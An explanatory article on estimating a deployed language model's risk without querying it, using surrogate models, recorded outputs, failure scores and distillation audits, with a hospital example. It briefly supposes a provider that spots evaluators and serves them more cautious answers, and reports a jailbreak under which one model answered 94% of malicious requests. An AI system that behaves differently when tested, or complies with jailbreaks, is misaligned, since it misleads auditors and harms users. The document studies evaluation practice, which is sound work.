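# Assessing the Risk of a Black-Box AI Model Without Querying It: Surrogate Labels and Their Limits

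## What does it mean to assess a model without querying it?

Assessing an AI model without querying it means estimating how often the model would give harmful or wrong output without sending it any prompts. To evaluate a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, an evaluator normally submits a set of prompts and has people or software grade the replies. When the prompts are confidential, the calls cost too much, or the provider refuses access, the evaluator often uses evidence from a second model instead, assuming that the two will fail on roughly the same prompts.

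Engineers have long done something similar. When a simulation of the airflow over a wing takes days, they fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate model, to a few runs of the simulation and use the surrogate for everything else. But engineers build the surrogate from the simulation's results and can check it against more of them. An evaluator who never queries the AI model has no such results and must start by assuming that the surrogate resembles the model.

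### A hospital and its messages

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a commercial language model to draft replies to patient messages. It wants to know how often the drafts would contain dangerous advice. It has thousands of real messages it could use for testing, but it is not allowed to send them to an outside company.

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists gave the drafts a total of 156 ratings. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of the ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or miscommunicated how urgent the situation was.

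The hospital wants a number for the model on offer and its own patients, but that figure describes an older model and invented messages. Most of the literature has a similar problem with its messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, and most used simulated or de-identified messages.

The *target model* is the deployed commercial model whose risk the hospital wants to assess. Outsiders send prompts to the target and receive its outputs through an *interface*, usually an API (a connection that lets one program call another) or a chat page. A *surrogate model* is one that the hospital can run freely, for instance on its own servers, and uses in the target's place. A *judge*, which may be a physician or another language model, reads a prompt and an output and assigns a label such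 as harmful or harmless. A *pre-label* is a label that the evaluator assigns without first observing what the target does.

*Risk* here means the share of prompts from a stated pool on which the judge labels the target's output harmful or wrong. It does not account for how bad each harm would be or whether a clinician would catch the mistake before the reply went out.

Measuring this share is simple with an open interface. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked five public chatbots 60 questions about painful diabetic nerve damage and kept the first complete answer to each. Five reviewers marked an answer unsafe only if they could name a specific and plausible path from the text to harm, such as delayed treatment or misuse of a medicine. Vagueness or imprecision alone did not count. The unsafe share ranged from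 5.0% (three of 60 answers) for the safest chatbot to 15.0% (nine of 60) for the least safe. With so few questions, a statistical test detected no overall difference between the five chatbots, so chance may explain some of the spread. If the gap is real, a hospital that measured the safest chatbot but bought the least safe would underestimate its risk by a factor of three.

Gu and colleagues also point out that they tested products as deployed on certain days in July 2026, rather than stable underlying models. The same caution applies to any target, because the risk may change when a provider changes the model, the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt, or the safety filters.

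### Levels of access

How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends on what they can access. An evaluator with the least access has nothing from the target model, like the hospital before it signs a contract. One with slightly more access has recorded outputs that somebody else produced, such as transcripts, decision logs or old test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists logs of model outputs among the materials that a company may give an auditor.

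At least one law relies mainly on records of this kind. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of software that helps employers screen job applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the auditor must use "historical data" collected while employers used the tool, and may use made-up test cases only when there are too few historical data for a statistically significant result. Without submitting any new applications, the auditor can compare how often the tool selected men and women, but records cover only the cases that arose.

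Queries remove that restriction because the evaluator chooses the input. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to tokens (words or word fragments) in its output. These show how close the model came to answering differently. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) could get them for the few most likely tokens from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini model, but left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those don't provide them to users. The highest level of access is having the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model privately, which solves the hospital's problem.

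Query-level access is commonly called "black-box access", which usually means that the evaluator can give the model any input and see the output, but cannot see its internal workings. The term is misleading here because it suggests that the evaluator sees nothing. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses it in the usual sense. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines it as the ability to query a model and examine its outputs, and lists "no external access before deployment" as a separate, lower level. According to Brundage and colleagues, black-box access is typical of most third-party evaluations today. An assessment without queries therefore gives the evaluator less access than the ordinary black-box case.

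Usage of these terms varies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, write about investigations after an incident, where a black-box investigator has only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour. They argue that such an investigator must often reason through surrogates and reaches less confident conclusions, and they list measuring that uncertainty as an open problem. The meaning of "grey-box" varies even more. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to deployment logs and system prompts, while Charnock and colleagues use it for access to log-probabilities or some internal signals. It is therefore safer to state what the evaluator has access to than to rely on these labels.

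Cen and Alur would object to assessing a model without querying it. They call black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, because models with the same training data or the same architecture can behave quite differently. Their argument concerns auditors who receive a developer's data or model design instead of access to the model, but it applies at least as strongly to a surrogate from another company. They do mention related open-source models as a source of extra information, but as a complement to queries.

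### Three practices under one name

"Pre-labelling" can refer to any of three procedures, which rest on different assumptions.

In *surrogate answering*, the surrogate replies to the prompt and the judge labels that reply. The hospital would run an openly available model on its own servers, give it the patient messages, and have physicians mark the dangerous drafts. If the hospital then reports the share of dangerous drafts as the commercial model's risk, it is using the surrogate's labels as if they were the target's, which is called *label transfer*.

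Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is fine for back pain. The surrogate's answer is yes, which the physician correctly labels harmful because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. But the target's answer might have been to ask a pharmacist first, and the label would then be wrong for the target. More careful judging would not fix this error, because the physician judged the surrogate's answer correctly.

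*Recorded-output labelling* avoids the difficulty. The judge reads outputs that the target itself produced earlier, perhaps during a trial at another clinic. No second model stands in for the target, so the labels depend only on the judge being right. That can be a large assumption when the judge is a language model. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology patients, used a language model to rate 6,291 question–answer pairs. It rated 45.0% of the answers as fully in line with medical guidelines. Its agreement with physicians was weak, at 0.38 on a coefficient (AC2) where 1 is perfect agreement, so the study advises caution about the model's ratings. Even with a perfect judge, the result describes only the prompts and the model version in the record.

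In *failure scoring*, the surrogate estimates how likely the target is to fail on a prompt directly from the prompt, without a reply. *CELEUS* (2026), a statistical method for evaluating models with less grading, uses such scores to approximate the target's loss, meaning its penalty for a bad answer, on items that nobody has graded yet. This is an easier setting than the hospital's, because the method has the target's outputs for the whole pool. Scores can also guide the choice of test items. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a surrogate with 7 billion parameters to help pick items for testing targets with up to 70 billion, but still estimated risk from the targets' own results. Without any outputs from the target, failure scoring assumes that the target fails on the prompts that the surrogate rates as hard or dangerous.

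*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) compares close counterparts of all three: filters that read the prompt alone, the target's fresh response, or the draft responses of small stand-in models.

Surrogate answering and failure scoring thus both need two models to behave alike, while recorded-output labelling does not. Researchers can measure this similarity, at least when they can query the target. Chlenski and colleagues measured it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by correlating how strongly each model leaned towards one answer over the other. Between open and closed models, the squared correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.85, with a median of 0.67, where 1 means that one model's leaning predicts the other's perfectly. These figures come from benchmark questions and can't be applied directly to dangerous medical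 advice, but they vary too widely to assume that any two models behave alike.

### Notation and measures of agreement

Let the pool contain N prompts, and write x for any one of them. L_T(x) is the *target label*: 1 if the judge would label the target's output on x harmful, and 0 if not. L_S(x) is the *surrogate label*, which the same judge gives to the surrogate's output on the same prompt. Averaging over the pool gives

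R_T = (1/N) × the sum of L_T(x) over all N prompts,

and R_S in the same way from L_S. R_T is the risk that the hospital wants. R_S is the figure that it can compute. The notation treats each prompt as having one output, although a chatbot may answer differently on a second try. Gu and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the first answer.

R_T describes only the pool, and next year's messages will differ from this year's. If the pool is a random sample of the messages the model will receive, a standard bound that *CELEUS* also uses places R_T within √(ln(2/α) / 2N) of the long-run risk with probability at least 1 − α. For 1,000 messages and α = 0.05, this margin is about 4.3 percentage points, even if the evaluator knows every target label.

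To see how surrogate labels relate to target labels, imagine that the hospital somehow obtained both for 1,000 messages. The counts below are invented.

| | Target output harmful (L_T = 1) | Target output harmless (L_T = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate output harmful (L_S = 1) | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Surrogate output harmless (L_S = 0) | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of positive target labels that the surrogate labels match. The target does harm on 100 messages, and the surrogate labels are positive for 60 of them, so sensitivity is 0.60. *Specificity* is the same share for negative target labels, which here is 855 of 900, or 0.95. Accuracy is less informative. The surrogate labels match the target labels on 915 messages, or 91.5%, but labeling every message harmless would give 90%.

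R_T is 10% and R_S is 10.5%. These rates are close, even though the two labels disagree on 85 messages, because the 40 missed harms and the 45 false alarms nearly cancel. A hospital that wanted only the overall rate would, by luck, get a good estimate, but one that wanted to know which messages to keep away from the model would miss two in five of the dangerous ones.

Both measures compare two labels from the same judge. If the judge overlooks the same danger in both the surrogate's output and the target's, the labels agree and the table looks better than it should. The hospital also cannot fill in the table without target labels, which it does not have.

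Failure scoring gives each prompt a number, so it needs a measure that does not depend on a cut-off. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose the target does harm on two prompts, which the surrogate scores at 0.9 and 0.4, and no harm on three others, which it scores at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful prompt has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

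AUC measures only how the scores are ordered. Halving every score in the example leaves the AUC at 0.83 but cuts the average score, which an evaluator might report as the target's risk, from 46% to 23%.

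## Why would an evaluator avoid the target's interface?

Evaluators who could query a model sometimes choose not to, because they want to keep their data private or save money. Others can't, because the provider refuses them access. Others suspect that the provider would treat a test differently from ordinary use. Some of these reasons justify sending no prompts, while others only justify sending fewer prompts or negotiating better terms.

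### Keeping records and test questions private

A hospital that submits a patient's message to a model loses direct control over the message, because the provider processes prompts on its own computers or a cloud company's. Benchmark makers worry about contamination, which happens when their test questions end up in a later model's training data. That model may then score well because it has seen the questions before.

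*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) reviewed papers that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 during the first year after ChatGPT's release. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 (about 42%) had used ChatGPT's web page, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what users typed. These evaluations exposed about 4.7 million samples of test data from 263 datasets to OpenAI. The review did not count data sent through the API, because OpenAI's terms excluded that data from training.

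OpenAI could have used these data, but nobody outside the company knows how much of them it did use. The count is also rough. Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had submitted a whole dataset unless their paper mentioned taking a sample, which may make the total too high. When several papers used the same dataset, they counted only the largest leak, which may make the total too low.

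A leak of test questions can matter even if it doesn't include the answers. Researchers usually submit the questions with instructions for the task, and Balloccu and colleagues cite evidence that training on such text improves performance on the task. They also cite a finding that ChatGPT, after updates, did better on benchmarks that researchers had already shown it. This finding is only suggestive, since an update can improve a model for many reasons.

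API terms now largely rule out this route. OpenAI has not trained on API data by default since March 2023. Anthropic promises in *API and data retention* never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission. Terms for free services can differ. In April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allowed Google to use prompts from unpaid use to improve its products, and allowed human reviewers to read them.

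But a provider that does not train on prompts may still store them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Customers can apply for "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store prompts or replies after answering. Several exceptions affect evaluators in particular. Both OpenAI and Anthropic exclude batch processing, a convenient way to submit thousands of prompts at once, and OpenAI also excludes the part of its API meant for running evaluations. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, and many safety tests consist largely of prompts that such systems should flag.

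For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, publishes some of its tasks and divides the rest into two sets. It sends the "semi-private" set to commercial APIs only after the provider has agreed to zero data retention, and it restricts the "private" set to a few trusted parties. Each of these two sets has 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the semi-private tasks carry some risk of leakage.

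ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks over time. If the gap narrows, models may have become familiar with the hidden tasks. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, and it turns off web search during tests because a search could leak a hidden task to the web.

This policy led to a standoff in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required every user to accept 30-day retention. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for Fable 5 and its successors, so the organization has since found a way to test the model.

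Providers have also made concessions to their more cautious customers. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep that option for its most capable models and previewed a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the customer stores the content. A month later, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a similar reversal. Anthropic's own documentation describes a narrower change. Eligible organisations can avoid the 30-day retention requirement through the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, but it still applies to others unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

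Data protection is therefore a strong reason to avoid the interface when a law or contract forbids disclosure, or when a test only works if its questions stay secret. In other cases the evaluator can often negotiate terms with the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic both sign agreements that cover patient data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so an American hospital may be able to send its messages. The hospital would still have to trust the provider to delete them.

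### What a full evaluation costs

In 2022, researchers at Stanford released HELM, a broad suite of tests for language models, and ran it on 30 models. The open models took about 19,500 hours of GPU time, and the commercial ones cost about $38,000 more in API fees. Evaluators pay such fees by the token, and their bill is roughly

number of prompts × samples per prompt × price per reply.

Suppose the hospital has 5,000 patient messages and wants four replies to each, because the target may answer differently each time. Each message with its instructions takes 1,000 tokens, and each reply takes 500. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, one reply costs $0.005 + $0.0125 = $0.0175, and all 20,000 replies cost $350.

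Grading the replies costs far more than the calls. A physician who spends two minutes on each reply would need about 667 hours. A surrogate does not reduce this work, because somebody has to grade its replies too. A language model could grade more cheaply, but it could also grade the target's replies. For short questions and answers, the price of the calls is therefore a poor reason to use a surrogate.

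Agents, which work through a task in many steps, are much more expensive to test. In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the ARC test, a model plays unfamiliar games by choosing one action after another. ARC Prize's 2026 post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that the foundation spent more than $10,000 in API fees to test one model on 55 games, or at least $182 per game. The foundation had also changed its standard instructions for models, but decided not to retest six earlier models because this would have cost an estimated $40,000.

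ARC Prize now limits each run to $10,000 and reports a single run instead of an average over several. This saves money but makes the reported result depend more on chance. Suppose an evaluator can afford only 55 agent tasks, chosen at random from a large pool, to estimate how often the agent fails. The bound from the previous section gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 55)), or about 18 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 4.3 points would take 1,000 tasks, costing $182,000 at $182 each.

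So cost is a serious obstacle when evaluating agents, but it rarely prevents an evaluator from querying the target at all. Someone who can afford 55 target runs has 55 results that a surrogate cannot supply, and can use them to check the surrogate's predictions about the rest. Using a surrogate also saves money only if the surrogate is cheap to run, and a small model that fails at most agent tasks may be a poor guide to a large one that succeeds.

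### When the provider restricts access

Some models are not open to the public. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved partners. An evaluator without approval could test Fable 5, the public version of the same model with extra safeguards. Those safeguards block many questions about biology and cybersecurity, so the tests would give the least information about the areas where Mythos might be most dangerous.

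Public access can also end suddenly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July. An evaluator in the middle of a test would have had to wait almost three weeks.

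Legal risk discourages some evaluators even when they have access. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, warns that researchers may face claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement or getting around a provider's terms of service. It says that a 2021 Supreme Court decision may have narrowed the federal law against computer misuse, but that researchers' fears persist.

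Evaluators who test for dangerous behaviour may also look like the people a provider wants to keep out. OpenAI says its new monitoring is meant to catch patterns including repeated probing of safeguards and threats disguised as routine research. A safety test with thousands of harmful prompts could easily resemble either. Alerts can lead OpenAI to take enforcement action, but customers can appeal and explain what they were doing. An evaluator could lose an account halfway through a test, so they should arrange permission beforehand. Rate limits, which cap the number of requests in a given period, are a smaller problem because the evaluator can usually spread the test over more days.

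An outright refusal is the strongest reason to use a surrogate, because the evaluator has no other way to produce fresh outputs. But it also prevents the evaluator from checking whether the surrogate behaves like the target. Before accepting the refusal, the hospital should press for access, since it can decline to buy a model it isn't allowed to test.

### When the provider treats some prompts differently

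An evaluator may also worry that the interface gives a misleading picture of the target. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic's classifiers (automatic filters) screened every prompt before it reached the model. As *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes, the API refused flagged prompts unless the evaluator had chosen to pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically, and the coding app Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators who didn't check the log could mistake Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's.

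The effect on scores was sometimes large. The testing company Vals AI explains in *Claude Fable 5* that it used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because of the many refusals. With this fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead, the score fell to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

None of this is a reason to avoid the interface if the evaluator wants to know the deployed product's risk. The filters are part of the product, and a customer who sent the same prompt would encounter them too. If a filter stops a dangerous answer, the patient never sees it, so the target label should be "harmless". A surrogate without those filters would reflect the product's risk less accurately. The evaluator only needs to record which model produced each reply and repeat the test if Anthropic adjusts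 the filters.

A provider could recognise an evaluator by its account name, familiar benchmark questions or an unusual burst of traffic, and give only that evaluator more cautious answers. The Fable 5 episode is not evidence of this, because the filters responded to the content of the prompts and applied to everyone.

An auditor who queries a system sees what it did during the test, and a provider that controls the system could change it afterwards. Cen and Alur write that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but later in the same paper they list as an open problem how to ensure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system. Because of the possibility of later changes, the second statement is more convincing.

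Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, of which only the highest lets an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels unachievable with current techniques and institutions.

Suspicion that the provider would interfere with an evaluation is a weak reason to use a surrogate. Running a surrogate privately prevents interference but doesn't show whether the provider would have interfered. Outputs that the target produced for ordinary customers are better evidence, because the provider didn't know they would be judged. The evaluator could also send a few test prompts through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers, if the terms of service allow it.

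### The case for queries as a minimum

The main objection to avoiding the interface is that an audit without queries lacks direct evidence about the system. Cen and Alur reach this conclusion by considering what else an auditor might receive. Training data can reveal that a group is underrepresented, and a description of the training procedure can expose a bad design choice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. The model's architecture, without the learned weights, shows how the parts fit together. But models that share any of these can still behave differently.

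Only access to the trained model avoids this problem, and queries are the weakest form of such access. Cen and Alur note that queries also reveal little about trade secrets and let an auditor use the same test on systems with different designs.

Their statistical framework makes the objection more precise by treating an audit as a test of whether a model meets some requirement. For the hospital, the requirement might be that the target's risk, R_T, is no more than 5%. A useful test is likely to fail a model that breaks the requirement (a high true positive rate) and unlikely to fail a model that meets it (a low false positive rate).

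Suppose the hospital has only the surrogate's risk, R_S, and fails the target if R_S is above 5%. Because R_S does not depend on the target, the hospital would reach the same verdict whether the target was safe or dangerous, so the test's true positive rate equals its false positive rate. Collecting more surrogate outputs would not change this.

To get any further, the hospital has to assume something about how the two models are related. It might assume that R_T and R_S differ by at most 3 percentage points. If R_S is 10.5%, as in the previous section's invented table, R_T is then at least 7.5% and the target fails. But if the difference could be as large as 8 points, R_T could be anywhere between 2.5% and 18.5%, and the hospital can't tell whether the target passes. The hospital can't determine from the surrogate's outputs which assumption is right.

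Cen and Alur acknowledge that every audit needs some assumptions, for instance about which inputs the system will receive. Even an auditor who queries the target has to assume that the test prompts resemble real ones. That auditor can check the assumption by comparing the prompts with real ones, but an evaluator without any target outputs cannot test whether the surrogate resembles the target.

A preliminary screen does not need to meet the standard of an audit. The hospital might run its 5,000 messages through a surrogate, find 400 that lead to dangerous drafts, and examine those first once it gains access to the target. If the surrogate is wrong about some of them, the hospital wastes a few queries. NTIA likewise says that the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. It suggests that a researcher looking for unlawful discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs,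 although those outputs must still come from the system itself.

This answer works as long as somebody later tests the target, including on messages that the screen did not flag. It fails if the hospital approves the model on a clean screen alone, because nobody would discover the dangers that the surrogate missed. In the invented table, the surrogate missed 40 of the target's 100 harmful replies.

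The reply also fails if the hospital wants to choose between products, because a single surrogate gives the same value of R_S for every model. Gu and colleagues tested five chatbots and found unsafe shares between 5% and 15%, but a single surrogate would have given all five the same value. That value also would not change if a provider replaced its model with a worse one.

If a provider refuses to allow a test, a hospital can decline to buy until the provider allows one or supplies convincing results, so it doesn't need a surrogate to reach its decision. The hospital is then presuming that the system doesn't comply until the provider shows that it does. Cen and Alur point out that the starting presumption decides who has to produce the evidence. A provider has little reason to disclose anything if the auditor presumes compliance, but has to make the case if the auditor presumes the opposite.

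### What outside auditors are asking for

Other researchers want to go well beyond queries. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare current black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. A model's behaviour can change with its deployment setting, and an outside tester can try only some of the possible inputs. Tlaie and Farrell argue that evaluators with access to the model's internal workings could find weaknesses that those inputs did not trigger. They may be too optimistic about how much the available methods can reveal, but they are right about untested inputs, and the same problem applies to surrogates.

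Brundage and colleagues call for "deep, secure access to non-public information". This would include the model's internals, records of how the company trained the model and makes safety decisions, and interviews with staff. The amount of access would depend on the audit's scope and level of assurance. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a confidentiality agreement.

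They recommend the lowest of their four levels, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier model developers. The most advanced companies should soon reach the second level, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. They also propose safe harbours to reduce the legal risk that NTIA describes. These would legally protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices.

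Under this proposal, every finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, an auditor would have to reassess the system after a major release or a serious incident. If the same rule applied to surrogate assessments, the evaluator would have to name the version of the target that the surrogate is supposed to resemble, and withdraw the estimate when the provider replaces that version.

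Even if companies agreed to all of this, the hospital might not get its answer. Auditors would examine a company's general safety and security, and the public might see only a summary or a redacted report. An audit could show that the company tests its models carefully and that its safeguards work as claimed. But the hospital would still not know how often the model answers its patients' messages with dangerous advice, unless somebody tested the model on those messages or very similar ones.

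## What can stand in for the target?

An evaluator who can't run the target on the real prompts needs a substitute. The closest is a private copy of the target's weights, and the most distant is a forecast from other models' results.

| Stand-in | What the evaluator needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own weights | The weights and enough hardware | Filters and hidden instructions in the provider's service |
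| An earlier version or smaller sibling | A related model that the evaluator can run | Effects of later training or greater size |
| A student trained on records | Stored inputs and the target's outputs | Anything the target used that the records lack |
| A copy built from queries | Often hundreds of target outputs, but not for the confidential prompts | Behaviour that the queries did not cover |
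| An unrelated open-weight model | The other model's weights and enough hardware | Anything peculiar to the target |
| A statistical prediction | Many other models' results on the same prompts | Failures that the other models do not share |

### The target's own weights

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has evaluated several Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detail on how the models were hosted. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to either developer's API or to other companies that host the models.

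Small differences between a private copy and the provider's can affect results. GLM-5.2 comes in a full version and a compressed one, which stores each weight less precisely. CAISI used the compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve it to its own users. The model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. CAISI checked its set-up for mistakes by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics contest.

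This check doesn't cover the rest of the provider's service. CAISI warns that tests through the developers' APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, without adding filters, because someone who hosts these models would run them that way. In the same safety tests, it left the American developers' filters on. The comparison suits a hospital that plans to host GLM-5.2 itself, but a customer of Z.ai's service might encounter filters that CAISI didn't test.

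The same caution applies to an earlier, more widely reported result. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American reference models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI also ran the weights locally in this evaluation. The 94% figure therefore applies to the weights, and DeepSeek's app may behave differently.

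Testing is harder before the developer publishes the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and a few days before the company planned to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not say who was hosting the model.

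### Earlier versions and smaller siblings

If the target's weights are closed, its developer may still have published an older or smaller relative, but how well a relative works varies widely. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no reading test, Chlenski and colleagues found the closest match between Llama 3.1 and 3.3, successive versions of Meta's model with 70 billion parameters each. Their squared correlation was 0.96. Two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached 0.80, less than the 0.85 between Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The smallest Qwen, with half a billion parameters, matched every other model poorly, including the larger Qwens.

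Even an earlier version of the same model can be a poor stand-in if the developer has since trained the model further. CAISI (2025) published scores for DeepSeek's R1 and for R1-0528, an update released a few months later. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the two scored 87.5% and 89.0%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which requires a model to fix real software bugs, they scored 25.4% and 44.6%. An evaluator who used R1's scores to estimate the update's would have been 1.5 points too low on MMLU-Pro and about 19 points too low on SWE-Bench Verified.

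The same table shows a similar pattern for OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, and its closed GPT-5. They were four points apart on MMLU-Pro and 20 points apart on SWE-Bench Verified. Sibling models can also differ in their safety training, so similar test scores don't show that two models refuse the same requests.

### A student trained on recorded outputs

Some evaluators don't have the target's weights but have records of its outputs. They can train a new model, called a *student*, to reproduce those outputs. Engineers call this distillation and usually use it to make a smaller, faster version of a large model.

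Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, used student models to audit risk scores, such as those courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. They assumed the auditor could not query the scoring system and had only a table with one row per person, containing some facts about the person, the system's score, and what happened afterwards.

The auditor first trains a *mimic model* to predict the recorded scores. If S(x) is the system's score for person x, M(x) is the mimic's score and there are T people, training minimises

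(1/T) × the sum of (S(x) − M(x))² over all T people.

The auditor then trains an *outcome model* on the same facts about the same people to predict what actually happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. If the two models treat a fact differently, the scoring system may be giving it too much or too little weight.

Tan and colleagues built both models as sums of curves so that they could compare them. Each curve plots how much one fact about a person, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the risk. Subtracting the outcome model's age curve from the mimic's shows the ages at which the score is higher or lower than the outcomes justify. Neural networks have no such curves to subtract. The scores and outcomes also have to be on matching scales. One score hardly varied with the outcomes below 350 and then rose steeply, so Tan and colleagues rescaled it before training the mimic.

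They tried the method on four data sets. For two of them they already knew something about the scoring rule, so they could check the mimic's answer:

- *Stop-and-Frisk.* Other researchers had published a simple formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police was carrying a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. Tan and colleagues used it to score 126,457 stops from 2012. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other fact a weight of zero.
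- *Chicago Police.* The police scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The data contained 16 facts about each person, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

They knew much less about the other two systems. Lending Club, an online lender, graded loans by risk. Among loans from 2007 to 2011, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than later. This difference was much weaker in the lender's scores than in the actual outcomes, possibly because the company was slow to update its model.

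The fourth system was COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained the data from a Florida county through a public records request. The mimic and the outcome model agreed about the effect of previous offences, but compared with the outcomes, COMPAS seemed to rate Black defendants and women too high, and white defendants, men, and 18- and 19-year-olds too low. Tan and colleagues caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect historical discrimination, and that the data included few people in some groups, such as those aged 18 to 20, who made up only 3%.

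These differences are informative only if the mimic is a good copy of COMPAS, and it was not a very good one. Tan and colleagues tried several kinds of model, and none had a typical error (root-mean-square error) below 2 points on COMPAS's ten-point scale. The small sample of fewer than 7,000 people probably explains little of this error, since adding 3,000 people reduced it only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people increased it only to 2.1.

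The other possible reason was that COMPAS used information that ProPublica didn't have. Tan and colleagues tested for this by measuring the correlation between the errors of the mimic and those of the outcome model. Suppose COMPAS used defendants' employment history and ProPublica's data left it out. If employment history also helps to predict reoffending, both models should make large errors on the same people. The correlation for COMPAS was between 0.10 and 0.13 (95% confidence interval), while for the other three systems it was close to zero. Tan and colleagues concluded that ProPublica's data probably lacked at least one key feature.

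The test would miss a fact that COMPAS used but that had no bearing on reoffending, which is the kind of fact an auditor would particularly want to find. Leaving it out would make the mimic less accurate but would not affect the outcome model, so their errors would not be correlated. The COMPAS results are best read as leads to investigate, as Tan and colleagues present them.

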